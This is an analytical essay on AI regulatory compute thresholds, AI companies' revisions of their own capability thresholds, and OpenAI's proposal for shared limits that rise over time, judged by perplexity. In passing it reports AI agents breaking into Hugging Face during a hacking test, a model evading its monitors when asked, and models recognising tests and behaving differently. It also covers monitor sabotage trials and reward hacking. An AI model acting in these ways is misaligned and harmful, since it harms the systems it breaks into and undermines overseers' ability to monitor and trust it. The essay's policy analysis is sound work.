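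Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less", and notes that the count includes reinforcement learning. The writer saw this as bad news for proposals to ban or monitor training above a compute level. Another user replied that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26.

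The disclosure nearly rules out a frontier-relative raise to 10^26, because the presumption is meant to cover the most capable models and some of them would have fallen below that threshold. The largest training runs may well have passed 10^26, but the threshold has to be lower than the smallest run that produces a leading model, and the compute used in that run may have grown little since 2023. A modest raise, to about 3×10^25, could still work if every leading model were above it. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic gave no figures for individual models.

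If the Commission reviewed the threshold, it could find that no figure separates outdated models from leading ones. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and competitors have long since overtaken, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. If a leading model of 2026 took about the same, any threshold that covered it would also cover Llama. The Commission would have to distinguish the two through tests, rebuttals or individual designation.

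The statement fits the direction of the hazard-based argument, because it means developers can now reach the frontier with less compute than outsiders had assumed. It gives no yearly rate, so it does not confirm the sixfold estimate, but it does suggest that the estimate could be too low. Researchers who calculate efficiency from public estimates of compute will understate recent gains if those figures are too high for recent models. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so he was not arguing that regulators should ignore it.

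McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 for large developers in the United States since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on a Chinese technology news site. The company had earlier supported 10^26 as a starting point for California's law. He expected the lower figure to cover more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', because he believed that Anthropic trained more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule likely to bind it more than its rivals, although it already does much of what such laws require, so the extra burden may be small.

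IT之家 also reports that McCandlish said relying on 10^26 had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. If the models involved were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the incident is the most direct evidence yet of harm from models between the European and American thresholds. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use, so OpenAI would need to confirm the claim.

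### Who may move the American figure

The American threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more compute than that. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Those models were far smaller than the largest models of the time, so the lower threshold makes sense only if it was based on hazard.

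Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and so could have changed either number without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty for every model above 10^26, and he did not have to give a reason specific to those models. The Biden administration's short-lived chip export rule had also used 10^26 to identify the AI models it controlled.

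California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review whether these definitions still suit the technology and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. The second factor favours a compute threshold, because developers can estimate compute before training begins.

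The department can only make recommendations. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because the bill singled out models by their size and cost.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a compute threshold of 10^26. The version legislators passed that June extended the law to smaller models made by distillation (training on a frontier model's outputs) if the compute cost more than $5 million. This addressed one way around a compute threshold without lowering the threshold for everyone.

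| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Reasons required for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The change must be necessary to reflect the state of the art |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | The Commerce Secretary, or the President by a new order | None about the models affected |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice | None, though the advisers must consider set factors |
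| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature | None |

Under the European arrangement, the Commission can act most easily and also has the strongest duty to explain itself. California's legislators could raise the figure to 10^27 without answering their own department's advice, and a court would ask only whether some legitimate aim could explain the choice. They would still have to win a public vote, with the department's reasoning available to them. The Commission needs no such vote, and its change takes effect unless an objection succeeds.

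If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 and the American states took Anthropic's advice, each side would have the threshold the other has now. California's department will have to weigh that advice soon, because its first recommendations are due within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure.

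## AI companies' revisions of their own capability thresholds

Lawmakers base thresholds on training compute because a developer can estimate it before a model exists. AI companies have also set their own thresholds, which depend on what a finished model can do. Each company writes its thresholds, tests its models against them and decides when to change them.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies name dangerous capabilities, test for them and promise safeguards once a model has them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 could. Testers check,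 among other things, whether the model can solve problems that come up in the laboratory. If the model reaches "High", OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it. The level is a trigger threshold, but it works like a cap if the company cannot build the safeguards.

A company can loosen a rule based on a capability threshold in several ways. Suppose the rule requires any model that can guide a novice to a weapon to have a filter that blocks nearly all dangerous requests. The company could raise the threshold by changing "novice" to "trained biologist", or keep the threshold and accept a filter that blocks less. It could also change how it judges models, for instance by treating every model as below the threshold until a laboratory trial proves otherwise, when it previously had to show that a model was safely below. Outsiders will notice a reworded threshold most easily,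 but the other changes can loosen the rule for just as many models.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. A model that reached it would have needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it no longer believed that abilities at that level called for ASL-3. The changelog cites no study for this judgement. Anthropic said at the time that none of its models had reached a dangerous threshold.

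The same revision changed Anthropic's rules for testing its models. Anthropic had promised to test them at least every three months and to keep a buffer large enough that a model trained with six times the effective compute would still be under the threshold. The new version allowed six months between tests and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general argument that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic (2026), on a page that records its revisions, admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. It judged the risk from both lapses minimal. It said it made the changes because a three-month cycle produced rushed tests and nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence.

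In May 2025 Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 security standard by narrowing the threats it covered. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that its main biological scenario involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. That may be right, but the timing was awkward, because eight days later the company applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4, for the first time.

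Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's capability thresholds. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed most often.

| Version | What a model or company must reach |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
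| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Double the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and not only researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | The same, but only if progress overall is speeding up |

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the entry-level threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The new policy instead calls for regular risk reports that cover this.

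The new threshold is much higher. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. The July revision then excluded an unclear case, in which AI tools make research twice as productive but chip shortages slow everything else, so capabilities improve at the usual rate. Anthropic reasoned that the usual trend might simply continue in this case, and it wanted the threshold to identify the start of runaway self-improvement.

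*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the higher threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after rewriting it, which is evidence against the suspicion that it made the change to avoid ever meeting the threshold.

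Under its policies of 2023 to 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide measures by itself. Its own plan for the research threshold includes ambitious security projects, close monitoring of AI development and an outside review of its risk reports, but no general promise to stop. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

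Anthropic also revised its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern." The March 2025 wording covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The newer wording broadens this to any well-funded team but sets a more demanding test, since the model must be able to stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

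### OpenAI and the first model at its highest level

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each risk category. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said it would not release anything above medium risk. Since April 2025, OpenAI has been willing to release a model at the High level if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

That contrast exaggerates the change, because the 2023 rating already took safeguards into account. A model with dangerous abilities could be released if it scored medium with safeguards on. The larger change was in how OpenAI judges the safeguards. It used to repeat its capability tests on the protected model, which it now calls a flawed approach. Since 2025, staff have written a separate report on each model's safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are enough.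 A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had left open how sure the group must be, so the document "isn't much of a commitment."

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. The new framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and investigations. OpenAI had rated its 2024 model o1 as medium for persuasion, so a rating one step higher would have blocked a later model's release. OpenAI justified the change with its new definition and offered no finding that persuasive models were harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected more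 broadly that the framework now covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

Changes to the framework go through the same process as a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The 2025 text was strictest about the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards such a model would need and promised to "halt further development" until it had. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

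On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By the time it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It was still training and testing on a smaller scale, and still promising to update the framework.

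OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI did not change the wording of the threshold, and a model that crossed it cost the company time and money. But the company worked out what a Critical model needs while it had one, Astra, waiting for release, and its evidence was specific to that model. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it, against 59% for its predecessor. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors, one of the main safeguards, when testers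 asked it to.

### Google DeepMind's additions

Google's published revisions mostly add duties. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, Google introduced a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) also extended the company's safety reviews to large internal uses of models that can speed up AI research. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of thresholds, meant to catch less extreme risks earlier.

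Google had some reason to expect the thresholds to matter. It had reported in 2025 that versions of Gemini 2.5 triggered its early warnings for cyberattacks and for help with weapons. Google sets these warnings below the thresholds.

Google's change to its definitions is harder to assess. Flynn and colleagues write that Google "sharpened" them to single out the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. A sharper definition can cover fewer models, and their announcement doesn't show the old and new definitions side by side or name who approved the new ones. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions.

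### When a rival does not keep up

All three companies have kept the option of doing less if their competitors do less. Google's February 2025 framework says the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

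Anthropic has widened the exception that lets it loosen its own restrictions. The 2023 policy allowed this in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lower safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 policy reverses the default. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model. If there are such competitors and it has strong evidence that all of them have good safeguards, it promises to match those safeguards, with delays if necessary.

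Anthropic concedes that evidence of either kind will often be missing because competitors' work is secret. Without that evidence, OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place, while Anthropic's allows the company to proceed, although Anthropic says it would still consider a pause. Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, and the company must say in the report if the total risk is high.

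A rival's conduct may be a good reason for a company to change its policy, as foreign supply sometimes was for export controls, but it is not evidence that the models are safe. Citing rivals also encourages the small-step argument, that each company adds only a little risk. If five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of some disaster, each can truthfully call its share small, though together they have added 10.

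### Were the first thresholds only guesses?

Companies defend their revisions by pointing out how little anyone knew at the start. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chat programs. Anthropic (2026), explaining that year's rewrite, reports that the fixed thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. It also supported a laboratory trial, but that result was ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

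Anthropic also argued that some of its old promises might be impossible to keep. A study by the research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible." Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards so that compliance was easy, but preferred to admit the problem. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Oxford research centre GovAI, agreed that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But GovAI feared that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

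The weakness in the first argument is that a guess can be wrong in either direction. If the early thresholds were only guesses, some revisions should have lowered them. Some did make the rules stricter, such as Google's new tier and the research threshold Anthropic added in 2024. Ambiguity doesn't favour a higher threshold either. In several doubtful cases, Anthropic took it as a reason to apply the safeguards early, as a cautious company would.

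Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a way to check revisions. A company would first state how much risk it accepts, as American aviation rules do by allowing a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. It would then choose a capability threshold that keeps the risk below that level. If better evidence showed the old threshold was stricter than necessary, the company could raise it and point to the same accepted risk, which would be close to a margin raise. They argue that deciding on the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder to rationalise decisions later. But they found that companies had no such figures, and they advise against relying on them alone, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and companies have an incentive to produce low ones.

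Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't specify what the justification must prove. Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the requirement may not apply to changes to that policy.

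### The Space Shuttle's seals

Critics of gradual loosening often cite the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets against hot gas. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers found erosion on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and found more after several later flights. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and managers approved the next launch.

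The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, criticized this reasoning in an appendix to its report. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Managers claimed a safety factor of three because tests had shown that a ring would fail only if it was cut three times as deep. Feynman replied that a bridge whose beams crack under the expected load has no safety factor, even if the cracks go only a third of the way through. The erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not know that the next damage would be no worse. He also found that managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers estimated it at closer to 1 in 100.

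The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the process the "normalization of deviance". She found that managers mostly followed the rules, which makes her account more troubling than one of rule-breaking. Engineers analysed each anomaly, ran tests and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk, and this record became the standard for the next flight. The night before Challenger's last launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against flying in weather colder than at any earlier launch. They had little data for such temperatures, and one of them later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe.

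NASA therefore had evidence at every step, but it mistakenly used survival as a substitute for understanding the damage. OpenAI guards against the same mistake in a footnote to its 2025 framework. It accepts past releases as evidence about existing risks but warns that new kinds of risk may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

Anthropic's October 2024 changes to its testing rules come closest to the pattern. The company missed its own standard, judged that no harm had resulted, and rewrote the standard to fit what it could do. The changes match the pattern only partly, because Anthropic disclosed the lapses and gave a plausible reason for preferring slower, better tests. But it had no new evidence that a smaller buffer was safe.

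Other revisions changed a rule just before it would have applied, without relying on the absence of earlier harm. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before using it, and dropped its entry-level research threshold once it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. It justified both changes with arguments about which threats matter. Those arguments may be sound, but they did not rest on new measurements of the models or of the people who might steal them. The same is true of OpenAI's decision on persuasion.

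Astra's release has the best claim to being based on new evidence, because OpenAI tested the model that had crossed the threshold and strengthened its protections before releasing it. But if nobody misuses Astra, that will be evidence only about a model with those protections. If OpenAI cited the lack of misuse as a reason to give the next Critical model weaker protections, it would repeat NASA's inference.

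## The proposal for shared AI capability limits that rise over time

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote rules for their own models, and each kept the option of doing less if competitors did less. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that all the leading developers would share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Developers would commit not to exceed an agreed level of capability until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on a higher limit with its own milestone.

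On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people, and they want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws to slow the most advanced developers. His colleague Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December.

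A limit can rise and still bind. Peach Bottom's owner has raised the reactor's power four times but may not choose to exceed the current limit. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called OpenAI's version of the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), his note on the post. Pachocki did leave out both the first limit and its starting date, as Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) pointed out. Whether an AI limit would bind depends on whether a developer could fail the test for the next one.

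### What perplexity measures

Pachocki wants to measure ability partly by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

A model that gives each actual next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A model that gives one word 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the square root of 2 × 8 is 4. A model that predicted every word with certainty and was always right would have a perplexity of 1.

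Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. The table gives Pachocki's approximate figures for OpenAI's models. The last two columns assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
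| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 2 | 50% |

A lower score means a better model, so raising the limit would mean lowering the number.

Pachocki prefers this measure because ordinary tests go out of date quickly, while researchers have tracked perplexity for years. He also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining, possibly as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring will keep up. He writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This is a good argument for a general measure, since developers cannot test for a danger they have not thought of, but it also means that no score marks a known danger. A first limit of 0.70 would rest on the expectation that something important happens near that score, which would also support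 a limit of 0.72.

### Two reasons for raising the limit

Altman wrote on X that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow," according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). These two conditions need different evidence.

Raising the limit on the basis of safety measures needs a new justification each time, because monitoring that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. OpenAI wants the first test to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. One widely used monitor is another AI system that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki gives a successor to this kind of monitor as an example of a milestone, but he doesn't say how well it would have to work.

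A usable milestone would have to include a figure. Testers could hide 300 sabotage attempts in a model's ordinary work and count how many the monitor catches. If it caught all of them, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. The figure should stay the same from one limit to the next. If developers could raise the limit whenever a monitor caught at least 95% of what the last one caught, a detection rate of 99% could fall to 77% in five raises.

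The 300 trials are weak evidence if the model behaves differently outside a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls such tests proxies, because nobody can try a model in every situation. In one study, OpenAI compared how models responded to warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected the warnings more often in real use, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. That is mildly reassuring about comparisons between current models, but OpenAI adds that stronger models are better at spotting artificial tests.

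The evidence should therefore come from a model between the old limit and the new one, but the old limit forbids training one. A waiver could solve this by letting one developer train a single model past the limit, keep it isolated and let outside testers try the monitor on it, somewhat as Vermont Yankee's owner raised the reactor's power in monitored stages. Pachocki asks developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range by the time anyone first uses them. That would put the evaluation after training, when the developer has already paid for the model and wants to use it.

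Altman's other reason for raising the limit, growing human ability, would make the increase a tracking raise. If the limit is meant to keep AI within some distance of people, it can rise as their ability grows, without new evidence about the monitor. Officials would need to measure human ability on the same scale as the models' and decide whose ability counts.

Perplexity is a poor scale for comparing models with people. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how well people predict text by having them guess the next letter of a passage, but OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, which most people cannot read. Scores that combine many tests, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, would be easier to compare with human results. Like IQ, such an index has no true zero, so "twice as capable as a person" would have no meaning on it, but a rule could still keep models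 within a set number of points of people.

Whether the limit tracks people working alone or people using AI matters more than the scale used to measure them. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in much of the twentieth century, so tracking unaided ability would justify almost no raise in the next few years. Tracking people who use AI tools would justify one raise after another, because each new model would improve their scores and so help to justify the next. Suppose the limit is always 10 points above what people score with the best tools. If they now score 140, the limit is 150. If a model at that limit then helps them score 146, the limit rises to 156.

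Altman did not say whether a raise would need both reasons or only one. OpenAI's argument for the limits suggests that it needs both. The company says that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its makers intend, could end up beyond human control. If so, proof that a model is well aligned and well monitored cannot be enough for a raise. Otherwise, the limit relative to people would add nothing to ordinary safety rules. Altman calls how much smarter than people AI should become "a very deep question" for society and leaves it open.

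### How ability can grow under an unchanged limit

Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's loss curve in return. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, because it measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, can make a model much more capable without changing the loss.

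He compared loss with capability scores, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The figures for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the industry had adopted a limit of 0.89 before these models existed, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

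Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz read OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The loss has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, so the measure has tracked recent progress better than progress in 2024 and 2025.

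Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements." He also thinks later training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. If he is right, a limit on pretraining would eventually bind, because developers would run out of abilities to draw out. GPT-4o and o3 suggest that this could take a while, since they differ by 22 points at almost the same loss, which is more than a year and a half of progress at Epoch's faster rate. During that time the limit would in effect rise without anyone having to justify it.

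A developer could also manipulate the score. Kaplan invoked Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have to meet it as a target. Under a cap, developers would be tempted to make their models look less capable. Suppose a model gives the right next token a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11. Its developer could flatten the probabilities so that the same token gets 60%, which would raise the loss to 0.51 even though the model would still rank that token first. An inspector could reverse this by sharpening the probabilities again, but would need the model itself and not just the reported score. It would be harder to catch a developer who left some kinds of text out of pretraining and taught the model the missing skills afterwards.

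The scores of honest developers are hard to compare too. Microsoft's AI chief made this point after the essay appeared, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Pachocki concedes it. Developers train on different mixtures of text and test on different collections. They also cut text into tokens differently, and Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary is enough to lower the score. Suppose two models each give a whole passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one cuts the passage into 6 tokens and the other cuts it into 12, their perplexities are 4 and 2, since 4⁶ and 2¹² both equal 4,096, although they predicted the passage equally well.

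Scoring per character instead of per token would remove that difference. Choosing the text is harder, because OpenAI's code favours models trained on similar code. An independent body could keep a secret collection of texts and replace it whenever any of it leaked.

Even if the score were well kept, equal changes in it would not mean equal gains in ability. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows how low the floor is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach that floor. If the floor were 0.50, moving from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove 10% of the avoidable loss, and moving from 0.74 to 0.69 would remove 21%. Both raises of the limit would be 0.05, but the later one would probably allow a larger gain in ability.

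Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goal. He cited Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which models with more pretraining did better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model he listed, had a misalignment score of 3.19, while Fable 5.2, the largest, had a score of 2.67. He cautioned that larger models may also be better at recognising a test, which weakens the safety argument for raising the limit.

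### Limits on speed and on the use of new models

Kaplan suggested combining capability indexes, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors who work inside the companies. He also suggested that developers wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

Amodei wants to put a similar wait into law. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* made more detailed proposals. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors. The wait would not apply to safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it. These waits would allow at most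 four to six such models in a row each year, but would not limit how much stronger each one could be.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the idea of an agreement to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate each year. Such a limit would rise by formula, like Colorado's revenue limit, even after a year without any progress in safety.

Amodei's plan also includes thresholds that work more like Pachocki's. Regulators could block the training or use of a model above a given level of capability if its developer had not improved safety to match. A body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, would choose the levels. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute, but he gave no figures either, and "to match" needs a definition, as Pachocki's milestone does.

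Capability tests are also falling behind the abilities most relevant to AI research, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR. A developer can track loss during a training run, as it can compute, and stop at the limit.

The inputs to AI research may be easier to measure than the capabilities that result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), by Westover and Sheffield, goes further and proposes restricting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. Because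 companies would have an incentive to relabel such work as safety research, Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that counts some harmless work as capabilities work to one that misses some capabilities work. Their approach would cover reinforcement learning, the main thing a perplexity limit leaves out, but it would slow progress without setting a level at which progress stops.

### Who would check, and what a breach would cost

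Outsiders cannot calculate a model's perplexity from its public answers alone, and companies treat the figures as trade secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A verifier would need access to the models and to the people who train them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators that kind of access, but METR's first results show that a company can still withhold much of the evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. Staff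 at both organizations were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

A government inspector could see everything and publish only whether the developer had passed. OpenAI's 2023 essay proposed something similar, an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspection would be better than relying on a company's own word, but other developers still couldn't check the grounds for raising the limit, and they would have to trust the decision if the limit is shared.

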